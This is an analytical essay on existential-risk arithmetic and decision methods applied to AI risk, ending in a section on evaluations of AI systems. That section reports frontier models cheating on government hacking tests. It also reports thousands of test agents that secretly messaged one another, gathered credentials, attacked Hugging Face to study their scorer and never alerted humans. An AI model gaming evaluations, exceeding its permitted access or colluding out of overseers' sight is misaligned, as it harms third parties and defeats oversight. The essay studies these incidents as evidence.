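Suppose each century contains 10<sup>9</sup> lives, as in Bostrom's example, and someone lowers this century's risk by 10<sup>−8</sup> without affecting later centuries. The expected gain is 10<sup>−8</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> ÷ *r*, or 10/*r* lives.

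| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Expected further centuries | Gain from the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 4 | 50 lives |
| 1% | 90% | 99 | 1,000 lives |
| 0.1% | 99% | 999 | 10,000 lives |
| 0.0001% | 99.999% | 999,999 | 10 million lives |

Even a one in a million risk per century gives only a tenth of Bostrom's figure. To have a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. Ord puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, nearly a hundred thousand times higher. Thorstad therefore thinks it misleading to call Bostrom's reduction small. A small change in the chance of surviving a billion years could require an enormous change in the risk per century.

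The other two errors inflate the figures further. In an earlier version, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the cost of reducing the risk from engineered diseases. They considered spending $250 billion to reduce this risk by 1 percent of its current level. In their most favourable case, this would save a year of life for every 12.5 cents. But people saved from a plague could still die in a nuclear war. If total existential risk is 20 percent per century, the cost rises to $50 per year of life, and if the programme reduces the risk only in this century, it rises to $250. The best global health charities can save a year of life for roughly $100.

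Thorstad also objects to assuming that there will be as many people as the Earth or the galaxy could support. In most rich countries, people have too few children to replace themselves. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if global fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. MacAskill had imagined 50 million billion (5 × 10<sup>16</sup>). Demographers can't reliably predict births thousands of years ahead, and Thorstad leaves out digital minds, which might multiply much faster than people. Even so, how many people a place could support is poor evidence of how many will live there.

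### Does a higher risk make prevention less valuable?

People who want society to do more about existential risk often emphasise how high it is, but in *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that under many assumptions this weakens their case. Suppose again that the risk and the value of each century stay constant. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 10 percent is then worth as much as cutting it from 2 to 1 percent, if later centuries keep the original risk. This is because the larger cut is ten times as likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is on average only a tenth as long. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth no more than one extra century of human life.

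In Thorstad's model, if a century contains ten billion lives, removing 1 percent of this century's risk is still worth 100 million lives. The model therefore counts against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but not against the claim that it is important, and Thorstad accepts that it may be important.

The problem remains even if later centuries are more valuable. Suppose the value of each century grows with the square of its number, so that the tenth is a hundred times as valuable as the first. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 4.5 times the present century if the risk is 20 percent, but about five million times if it is 0.02 percent. The case for astronomical value therefore still depends on humanity becoming very safe.

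Many of them accept what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will fall to a permanently low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. He compares two people who each have a 20 percent chance of dying every day. One faces this danger for a weekend and can then expect a long life, so it makes sense for her to spend heavily on protection. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she might as well enjoy the time she has.

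Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century during the dangerous period and 0.01 percent per century afterwards. If the period lasts two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries of human life. The same cut is worth about three centuries if the period lasts twenty centuries, and only a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far and so soon. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that as societies get richer, they will value safety more and extra consumption less, so they will eventually reduce the risk. Thorstad replies that the greatest dangers come from new technology more than from consumption, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a device that steers asteroids away from the Earth could also steer them towards it.

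He deliberately leaves out the argument that AI could end the dangerous period, which is central to a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Extinction risk and longtermism*. Nuclear war remains possible for as long as people keep nuclear weapons, but most of the danger from superintelligent AI may come during the transition to a world that has it. If we survive the transition, a benevolent AI might protect us from other dangers. The post gives a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

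Even if surviving this century gave humanity only a 5 percent chance of reaching Bostrom's full future, the reduction in risk he describes would still be worth five million lives (0.05 × 10<sup>8</sup>). A reader who asked why the figure was 5 percent and not 0.5 or 50 was told that it was a subjective judgement.

A constant rate is also a poor model of extinction risk for someone who isn't sure what the rate is. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the true rate was at least ten times lower. At a tenth of Stern's rate, the chance of surviving is about 37 percent. Someone who considers the two rates equally likely should put the chance of survival at about 18 percent. If she averaged the rates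 before calculating, she would get only 0.4 percent.

This is a strong reply to Thorstad's simplest model, but it makes the value of preventing a disaster depend on the most optimistic view of what comes afterwards, which is hard to test. Thorstad adds that if earlier calculations overlooked three important factors, there are probably others that nobody has considered. For AI, the hope of lasting safety also depends on a system powerful enough to protect humanity from almost everything and reliable enough not to be a threat itself.

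### Leaving out the distant future

The case for acting on AI risk can be made without astronomical numbers or tiny probabilities. Ord gave a 10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century. He estimated a 50 percent chance that human-level general AI arrives by 2120 and a 20 percent chance that it leads to catastrophe if it does, then multiplied the two. If these numbers are even roughly right, a person can care about AI risk for the same reason she cares about any other serious threat to her life.

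Shulman and Thornley make an argument of this kind in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They think the longtermist argument proves too much, because it would require governments to impose extreme burdens on people today for tiny reductions in existential risk, and most voters would refuse. They instead use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which compares the price of a safety measure with its value to people alive now.

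They combine Ord's 10 percent for AI with his 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe in the next century is 17 percent, or about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. They count a catastrophe as global if it kills at least five billion people. Since the world population is below nine billion, an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within a decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

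Some invented figures can illustrate the AI part of this. A 10 percent risk of catastrophe per century is about 1 percent per decade. If a catastrophe would kill five out of nine people, each person's chance of dying in one is about 0.6 percent per decade. A programme that removed a hundredth of that danger would save about 20,000 lives in expectation among 340 million Americans. At $10 million per life, roughly what American agencies use when they assess safety rules, it would be worth about $200 billion to the United States alone.

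If Ord's estimate were a hundred times too high, the programme would still be worth $2 billion. But Thorstad's answers to Carlsmith's six questions implied a risk of about one in five million by 2070. Spread evenly over five decades, that risk would make the programme worth less than $1 million. The argument no longer depends on how many people will live in the distant future, but depends heavily on probabilities that the reviewers of Carlsmith's report disagreed on.

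It also relies on two assumptions that need more support. Ord's figure includes futures in which people permanently lose control but stay alive. Shulman and Thornley treat all 10 percent as a chance of at least five billion deaths, so they may overstate the danger to present lives. A government also needs some evidence that its programme would reduce the risk, and the benefits of a safety test or research grant are much harder to estimate than those of a crash barrier.

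Shulman and Thornley conclude that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They think a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. They argue that governments should fund further measures, such as refuges that would help civilisation recover, only to the extent that present people are willing to pay for them for the sake of future generations. Citizens, rather than philosophers, would then decide how far to act on longtermism.

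Thorstad points out that longtermism may depend on the case for AI risk more than the other way round. Many longtermists consider AI the greatest existential risk this century, so weakening the case for AI risk would make their priorities less urgent compared with poverty and disease.

### Is it wrong to reason this way?

Some philosophers object to making moral decisions by calculation more than to the numbers themselves. In "Stop the Robot Apocalypse", a 2015 review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, Amia Srinivasan argued that effective altruism asks how an individual can do the most good within existing institutions and pays too little attention to the political causes of suffering. She wondered how anyone could calculate the expected value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary. In her view, the more uncertain the figures, the less the calculation helps and the more people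 fall back on common sense about what is worth doing.

Alice Crary made a deeper objection in "Against 'Effective Altruism'" (2021). Effective altruists try to compare all benefits from an impartial standpoint, which the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe. Crary denies that this detached view gives us the best understanding of what matters. She thinks we often need sensitivities acquired by living among others to recognise an injustice at all. On her view, people who insist on comparable measurements will therefore tend to favour whatever is easy to measure and overlook movements that try to change institutions.

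Defenders can answer that expected-value reasoning doesn't rule out political change. Someone who reasons this way should support a campaign if it would do more good than a donation. Much work on AI risk is already political, since it concerns laws, treaties and the power of large companies. Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher at Oxford, replied to critics of effective altruism that an individual can decide only what to do with her own resources, not what a whole community or state will do. People who refuse to calculate must still choose between causes, and they may neglect victims whom they never meet or who haven't been born.

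This answers Srinivasan better than it answers Crary. Srinivasan's worry about uncertain figures applies strongly to Bostrom's calculation and less to Shulman and Thornley's, which can tolerate large errors. Crary could accept every number and still object that a list of expected lives leaves out who has the power to impose risks and who has to live with them.

If removing 10<sup>−8</sup> of existential risk is worth 100 million lives, simple addition would also allow a government to kill a million innocent people to remove it. Defenders can reject this conclusion by accepting that people have rights that a large enough total benefit doesn't override. MacAskill and his co-authors claim only that we must help when we would give up comparatively little, which doesn't imply that we may sacrifice anyone else. But defenders who accept such limits can't settle what a government should do about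 AI just by showing which policy has the highest expected value.

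## One chain of reasoning or several separate viewpoints

Someone can accept expected-value reasoning and still doubt that a single calculation should decide what to fund or forbid. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and later head of Open Philanthropy, explained this doubt in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014).

A person who uses sequence thinking relies on one model of the world. She breaks a decision into questions, makes her best guess at each answer, and does whatever the guesses together imply. A person who uses cluster thinking looks at the decision from several viewpoints, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects. She works out which choice each viewpoint supports, then weighs these conclusions against one another.

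A sequence thinker and a cluster thinker may both calculate expected values and consider the same facts, but they differ in how much weight they give a calculation. In sequence thinking, one large enough number can outweigh everything else, even if it is a guess. In cluster thinking, the weight of a viewpoint depends on its robustness, which is how likely its conclusion is to hold up under more information and better models. If a shaky argument implies that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty, a cluster thinker gives it no more weight than an equally shaky argument for a factor of ten.

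Two estimates can give the same probability but differ in robustness, which is how well they would hold up under further study. A coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and further study will hardly change that figure. A donor might also guess that a new charity has a 50 percent chance of failing for some reason she hasn't foreseen, but a week of research could easily move that guess to 20 or 80 percent. Sequence thinkers normally use the two figures in the same way.

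Cluster thinkers also tend to practise what Karnofsky calls regression to normality. The stranger the action an argument supports, the more robust the argument has to be before they take it seriously. They can do this by treating "what seems normal is good" as one more viewpoint.

### Vaccines and space colonies

Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does basic research to improve the odds of space colonisation. His sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar and then lowers the estimates to account for everything that makes her uneasy.

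| Reason for the discount | Vaccination | Space colonisation |
|---|---|---|
| Understated costs or overstated evidence | 50% | – |
| Speculative calculation | – | 95% |
| Doubts about the organisation's competence | 50% | 75% |
| Less favourable expert opinion | – | 80% |
| Weaker record of similar charities | – | 95% |
| **Share of the estimate that remains** | **25%** | **0.0125%** |

After these discounts, the space charity still wins if its starting estimate is more than 2,000 times the vaccination charity's (25 ÷ 0.0125). Estimates about the distant future can easily be that large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vaccination charity saves one life for every $4,000. Colonisation would be worth 10<sup>16</sup> lives, and the space charity spends $1 million to raise its chance by one in a billion. That makes ten lives per dollar, or 40,000 times as many as the vaccines save. After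 all the discounts, the space charity is still 20 times as good.

If colonisation were worth 10<sup>14</sup> lives instead, the vaccination charity would win by five to one, and at 10<sup>18</sup> lives the space charity would win by 2,000 to one. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on the estimate of how many lives colonisation is worth, which nobody can check.

Karnofsky's cluster thinker starts from the same facts. She gives a lot of weight to the calculation for the vaccination charity, which is impressive and unlikely to be badly wrong, and little to the one for the space charity, which is even more impressive but much less certain. She is also fairly confident that the vaccination charity is better run, that experts prefer it, and that charities of its kind have a better record, so she gives to it.

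The sequence thinker divides the space charity's estimate by five because experts are less keen on it, but a larger guess about the future can always make up for that. The cluster thinker treats expert opinion as a separate reason, which a larger guess doesn't weaken. If she had a robust calculation in favour of the space charity, however, both procedures would lead to the same choice.

### What one wrong premise does

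Karnofsky illustrates sequence thinking with the economist Robin Hanson's argument for signing up for cryonics, which is having one's body or head frozen after death in the hope that future medicine can revive it. Hanson listed ten conditions that together would make it worthwhile and gave each a probability between 50 and 80 percent. The probability that all ten hold is about 11 percent if each has an 80 percent chance given the earlier ones, and about 0.1 percent if each has a 50 percent chance.

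If Hanson should have given one of the ten conditions a chance of only one in 100,000, the higher figure falls from 11 percent to about one in 750,000. It also falls sharply if he left out a condition that is very unlikely to hold. Mistakes in the other direction matter much less, because raising one condition from 80 percent to certainty increases the figure only to about 13 percent. GiveWell's post concludes that people who rely on such chains will usually overestimate how well an unusual plan will work.

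A single premise can also greatly change Carlsmith's six-premise estimate. If he had shared Thorstad's view that the chance of alignment being much harder than its alternative is only 0.1 percent, his total would have fallen from 5 percent to about 0.013 percent. But his total was a lower bound, so Karnofsky's argument is stronger against a plan that needs every step to succeed than against a warning about a danger with several possible causes.

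### Choosing well and finding new ideas

Karnofsky believes that cluster thinking leads to better decisions. He notes that good forecasting systems usually combine several models and prevent any one from dominating. If one part of such a system gave a result ten billion times as large as the others, its designers would first suspect a coding error.

He also imagines a drunk person who has thought of a clever reason to jump from a height. She could try to correct for being drunk by discounting her conclusion, but she would have to choose the discount while drunk. A fixed limit on how far any argument can take her from normal behaviour would be safer. Sober people are less impaired, but they can also overestimate their own reasoning. For example, an amateur who thinks she has found a bargain on the stock market is usually wrong.

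Karnofsky also points out that violent fanatics have often let one overriding goal justify terrible acts. He thinks that the worse the means are, the more robust the case for the ends has to be, and that making the ends sound larger doesn't make up for a weak case. A cluster thinker who gives separate weight to ordinary morality would need very strong evidence before accepting a plan to kill innocent people to reduce existential risk.

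Yet he thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, even more than it needs more cluster thinking. He believes most people pay far too much attention to what is normal, though effective altruists often pay too little. Someone who follows a chain of reasoning even when it contradicts conventional wisdom can discover that conventional wisdom is wrong. Other people can also check each step, and those who study a subject this way eventually understand it more deeply. Cluster thinkers often have sensible opinions about unfamiliar subjects but improve less with further study.

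Karnofsky therefore recommends sequence thinking for exploring an idea and cluster thinking for the final choice. He makes an exception for promising new ideas that are probably flawed, which he thinks can be worth supporting if doing so helps people test and improve them and doesn't crowd out better ideas. GiveWell was one such idea when he helped start it, since he expected many of its early beliefs to be wrong.

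Bostrom and Carlsmith identified a danger that few people had considered and broke it into questions that others could study. On Karnofsky's view, their arguments give people a reason to investigate the danger, but people should consult other viewpoints before making costly decisions about it.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind about AI

Karnofsky first heard the case for AI risk in 2007 and took nine years to make it a priority. GiveWell's blog (2010) published his opinion that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and deserved serious discussion. But he didn't think donors could do much good by giving to the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute was then called.

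In May 2012, Karnofsky published a long criticism of the Institute on LessWrong. The Institute wanted to work out a theory of "friendly" goals so that a superintelligent system would act as humans wished. He made three main objections:

- Even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the theory, switching on an all-powerful system built with it would go catastrophically wrong more than 90 percent of the time, because nobody could have tested it first.
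- The Institute assumed that advanced AI would be an agent that acts on the world. It could instead be a tool like Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to the user, who decides whether to take it.
- The Institute's scenario required many specific things to happen. He thought it more than 90 percent likely that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or make no sense.

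The first objection is about the remedy. If careful designers would fail nine times out of ten, building such a system is extremely dangerous, as the Institute also believed. The other two objections are reasons to doubt that the danger would arise in the form the Institute described.

He also judged the Institute from the outside. It had few impressive endorsements or achievements, and in 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, against a budget of $541,080. Some supporters told him that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected this argument as a form of Pascal's mugging and noted that the Institute's leading figures rejected it too.

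In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Holden Karnofsky writes that the Singularity Institute's lack of endorsements had mattered most to him. He had assumed that every important subject has a community of experts, and that if the experts ignored the Institute, they probably had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. He guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of these counterarguments.

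Karnofsky came to doubt this assumption for several reasons. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues weren't interested in the Institute's questions, or feared looking unserious if they discussed them, but had no particular reason to think the danger was unreal. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed with its central worry, and many of its points seemed to be new to researchers. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no researcher use his argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in early 2015 persuaded him that the hidden counterarguments didn't exist.

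He had also learned more about machine learning. Reinforcement learning might make an agent easier to build than a tool, and the new methods produced systems whose workings were hard to inspect. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, so the silence of experts meant much less than he had thought.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, added a more general reason. He used to distrust simple, logical arguments that lead to surprising conclusions and make people uncomfortable. After reading about the history of philanthropy and science, he thought such arguments generally deserved serious attention until someone found a flaw. Jeremy Bentham, for instance, reasoned from simple principles to the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women. Karnofsky still wanted a thorough investigation before people acted on such an argument, even if it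 had no obvious flaw.

Karnofsky's decision to make AI a priority combined both styles. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he argued that the cause was extremely important, that few funders were working on it, and that useful research was already possible. He reasoned from expected value that the stakes could make the risk of a globally catastrophic accident very important, even though he thought such an accident was not very likely overall. But he also called the decision a risk worth taking, committed mostly staff time in the first year, and planned to review the results after about a year, as his rule for promising new ideas would suggest.

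Karnofsky's history shows that a cluster thinker can change her mind about a strange idea, though sometimes slowly. It doesn't show that his later view is correct. Much of the evidence that persuaded him concerned other people's reactions to the argument, and he heard some of it from friends. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI, although he considered his changing social circle a minor influence.

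### What a cluster thinker would weigh now

Many people would start with surveys of experts. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) considered a 2014 survey by Müller and Bostrom the most useful. They asked leading AI researchers when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer for the 10 percent chance was 2024, and the average was 2034.

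He gave these answers little weight because he thought the researchers had replied off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. People who answer such surveys may also be unusually enthusiastic about AI, which would make their dates too early. But they may have ignored the money and talent then entering the field, which would make their dates too late. A forecast that gives an event a 10 percent chance by a certain date is also hard to test, since nine out of ten such events should not happen by then. The dates show when experts expect powerful AI, not whether they expect people to lose control of it.

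Karnofsky relied more on long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. These gave him much more detail than a survey could, but he acknowledged that the three were close friends and not a representative sample. He concluded that there was at least a 10 percent chance of developing transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did) within 20 years. He called this view moderately robust, and was much more confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1 percent or more.

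The superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions gave a more direct estimate of the risk, about 1 percent by 2070, though their skill may not extend to questions about the distant future.

People have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong, which is a reason for doubt. One of these forecasts, a 1960 model in which the population became infinite by 2026, was based on real data. However, nobody would be alive to record a correct forecast of extinction, so the record would look the same whether the forecasts had been foolish or humanity had been lucky. Failed forecasts of smaller disasters, such as famines, are better evidence that people exaggerate, because people would have survived to record the correct ones.

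The history of technology can support either side. Karnofsky believed that technological progress had mostly been very good for people, even when many had feared it, and he expected the same of AI on the whole. But he also pointed out that civilisation had gone through two transformations in the past 10,000 years, one of them within the past 300. Someone who compares AI with electricity or the car will expect society to adapt, while someone who has the industrial revolution in mind will expect larger changes. The industrial revolution didn't, however, take power away from humanity as a whole.

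AI developers have issued warnings too, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. They know more about their systems than outsiders do, and companies seldom tell the public that their products might kill everyone. But such a warning can also make a product seem powerful, attract investors, or encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The developers' reports about present systems deserve more weight than their predictions. In 2026, for instance, Anthropic admitted that its models write code faster than people can check it, which its engineers see every day.

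A 2026 estimate by Cunningham and colleagues suggested that AI progress wasn't yet accelerating by itself. That is less alarming, but it concerns only the speed of progress. Experiments in which AI models deceive people or resist shutdown are more directly relevant to loss of control.

These viewpoints overlap, so a cluster thinker can't simply count them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she starts with a 10 percent credence that AI is an extreme danger, and that each of three respected scientists is twice as likely to issue a warning if it is than if it isn't. If the scientists reached their views independently, their warnings should raise her credence to about 47 percent. If all three were only repeating what they had read in *Superintelligence*, she should count their warnings as one, which would raise it to about 18 percent. The right figure is probably in between, because scientists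 such as Hinton know a great deal about AI but often explain their fears with the philosophers' arguments.

Together, the viewpoints support taking the danger seriously but not any precise estimate of it. A cluster thinker would have good reason to support cheap measures such as safety research and the reporting of serious failures, but she would want more robust evidence before supporting a permanent ban on advanced AI. She should demand equally robust evidence from a company that wants to build a system it may not be able to control, because that is a drastic step too, even if it looks routine.

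### Can anyone check the weights?

The last few judgements show why cluster thinking frustrates its critics. Someone who disagrees with Carlsmith can name a premise and propose a different probability for it, but it is harder to argue with a person who finds no fault in an argument and still gives it little weight.

Helen Toner, who later worked on AI policy, commented on the GiveWell post that this can look very much like rationalisation, in which a person loses one argument and produces another. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistook one for the other. He gave intermediate weight to a credible person's view until he could tell which it was. Beckstead worried that if he had ten arguments for a view and somebody refuted one, he could always say that nine were left. He suggested that a good cluster thinker should re-examine the remaining arguments whenever one fails badly.

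Beckstead's advice would help. Before deciding, a cluster thinker could also write down her viewpoints, their rough weights, and what would change each weight. For example, a government that dismissed the case for AI risk because most experts disagreed with it would have to reconsider if the experts changed their minds. If it then cited the failure of past doomsday forecasts instead, without having mentioned them before, critics would have some reason to suspect that it had decided in advance.

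Sequence thinking is also less transparent than it looks. Anyone can see that a person has valued space colonisation at 10<sup>16</sup> lives, but the number may rest on the same sort of intuition a cluster thinker uses to set her weights. Karnofsky thinks people can often reach whatever conclusion they like by adjusting such guesses. Still, when a guess is written down, as with the space charity, a critic can calculate how much the answer depends on it, which she can't do with an unwritten weight.

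### Dangers without a precedent

A more serious objection is that cluster thinking is biased against dangers that have never occurred. Such a danger has no track record, has few recognised experts and sounds strange, so several of a cluster thinker's usual viewpoints will count against it even if it is real.

Robert Wiblin made a related point in a comment on the GiveWell post. Suppose we believe that nothing exists beyond the solar system, and we give a charity that promotes space colonisation full marks for importance but still rank it second. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10<sup>22</sup> times larger than we thought. The charity already has full marks, so it stays second. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinkers make fewer mistakes than sequence thinkers, but that their mistakes happen when the most is at stake.

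Karnofsky replied that refusing to react to the discovery might be perfectly rational, and denied that cluster thinking gives worse results on average. He had written a technical supplement to support this. It combines the estimates *e* from different models, giving each a weight of 1/*u*<sup>2</sup>, where *u* is its uncertainty:

Combined estimate = (*e*<sub>1</sub>/*u*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *e*<sub>2</sub>/*u*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + …) ÷ (1/*u*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + 1/*u*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + …)

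Suppose an ordinary model puts the value of a project at 10 lives, with an uncertainty of 1, and a speculative model puts it at 100 lives, with an uncertainty of 100. The combined estimate is about 10.009. If the speculative model instead gives a million lives, with an uncertainty of a million, the combined estimate is about 10.000001. As long as the uncertainty grows in proportion to the speculative estimate, a larger speculative estimate changes the combined estimate less.

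Beckstead found a case in which the formula seems to go wrong. One model gives a value of 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10, and another gives 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100. The formula gives about 1,089, although the value is almost certainly far higher if the second model is right. He pointed out that people usually treat models as alternatives and assign each a probability of being right. If the two are equally probable, the expected value is 5,500.

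Beckstead's distinction matters for AI. The formula works well for combining several rough measurements of one quantity, such as readings from thermometers of different quality. But "AI will remain under human control" and "AI will escape human control" are claims that can't both be true. Someone who gives the second a 5 percent chance should keep that 5 percent in her calculation, however confidently other people hold the first. Cluster thinking should lower the figure only if the other viewpoints are evidence against the second claim.

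Some viewpoints that seem to count against a new danger are weak evidence. We would expect a new danger to have no track record whether it is real or imaginary, so the lack of one tells us very little. Karnofsky found that expert silence can be weak evidence too, when he learned that the experts whose silence had impressed him hadn't studied the question. A careful cluster thinker, who weighs several viewpoints separately, can avoid much of the bias against new dangers by asking whether each viewpoint would look any different if the danger were real.

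She can't remove the bias completely as long as she limits how much the size of a disaster can count. That limit protects her from Pascal's muggings and from her own mistakes, but it would also make her underreact to a real, enormous danger whose probability she could estimate only roughly. The problem is smaller if the probability of an AI disaster is anywhere near 5 or 10 percent, because the case for acting then doesn't depend on astronomical stakes.

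## What tests of AI systems say about the arguments

When Bostrom wrote about paperclips in 2003, no AI system was capable enough to test his ideas on. Researchers can now give AI systems long tasks and watch what they do. A careful cluster thinker should want this evidence, because the results could differ depending on whether the danger is real.

The philosophical arguments led people to expect three kinds of behaviour. Systems would exploit badly specified goals by meeting them in ways people didn't want. They would resist shutdown or deceive people when that helped them reach a goal. And they would follow instructions literally even when the result was destructive, like the system in Russell's story that gives everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. Each prediction could be true without the others. For example, a system that cheats on a test may understand exactly what the testers wanted.

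### Cheating on tests

Before large language models, the evidence that systems exploit badly specified goals came mostly from simple agents in toy worlds, such as one that put a bucket over its head instead of watering tomatoes. More recent tests count against Thorstad's expectation that such failures would become rarer as systems grew more capable and were trained in more varied environments.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures how well new models can hack. The models play capture the flag, a game in which they score points for tasks such as exploiting a software flaw. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes models that scored points in ways the testers had disallowed. According to CyberScoop, AISI tested three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.7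 and Claude Mythos Preview), and all five tried to cheat.

Some models looked for solutions on the internet. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a more serious case, in which a model tried to get into AISI's own testing system. AISI had set up that task wrongly, so it had no honest solution. The attempt failed, but AISI thinks it might have worked against weaker security. AISI treats the reported rate of cheating as a lower bound, so the true rate may be higher.

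These results support the premise that developers will build misaligned systems. The models broke rules that the testers had stated, so a clear instruction isn't always enough to prevent misalignment. A likely explanation is that training rewarded the models for finishing tasks more reliably than it punished them for breaking rules, but the tests don't establish this. The tests also don't come close to showing catastrophic power-seeking, since a model that breaks a rule to get a higher score on a hacking test may have no goal that would lead it to seek control over humanity.

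### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent here is a running copy of a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They reported their findings in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

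OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program using one specified weakness and was told that any other method would count as a failure. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

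Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that proved success. But they had also read a paper about the test and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the codes. They apparently hoped to find records at Hugging Face that would show how the scorer worked. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer. This was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents had obtained the codes, so they could have passed with the ones they already had.

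Hundreds of agents gathered passwords, access to computers and help from one another in pursuit of a test score. This supports Thorstad's Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents will pursue things that are useful for almost any goal. The analysis found a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure in 66 of the 100 agents. The agents also gave little weight to other people's right to control their own computers.

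The incident doesn't support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because the agents seem to have sought only as much power as might help with the test. One agent that had assigned work to many others stopped pursuing the attack after finding no link between Hugging Face and its target. After Hugging Face cut off access, some agents noted the error and waited. An agent with a larger goal might find more power useful, but the attack doesn't show that such an agent exists. The damage was also far below the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's premise about high-impact failures.

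The agents' treatment of their own survival fits instrumental convergence less well. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs so that the others could learn from them. One still had a very large budget but decided that its chance of passing was already close to zero and wrote "Sacrifice rational." Bostrom could explain this, since he treats survival as a means to an agent's goals, and an agent may give up a means that no longer helps it. But his argument doesn't explain why the agent would help others with their tasks. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain it, but Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate that possibility.

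The agents' cooperation weakens the reassuring argument that a rare dangerous system might have to overcome other AI systems as well as people. During the busiest period, over 90 percent of the agents on the message board joined the attack. A search of about 1,300 records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Developers therefore can't assume that copies of a model, or closely related models, will report one another.

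Only a few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed another agent's plan to email a real researcher and ask for access to private data, because the email would probably be unwanted or manipulative. The other agent then dropped the plan. A more typical agent noted that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

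The investigation had serious limits. The records were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5 percent of the agents under investigation were copies of the same model, and nearly all the others were copies of an unreleased research model. The copies doing the analysis made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though Wijk and colleagues write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from removals they point out. The investigators didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse.

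One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get. A reader offered a simpler interpretation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful for that. This interpretation is close to Bostrom's view, since his argument never required machines to be hostile.

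### Deception, sabotage and shutdown

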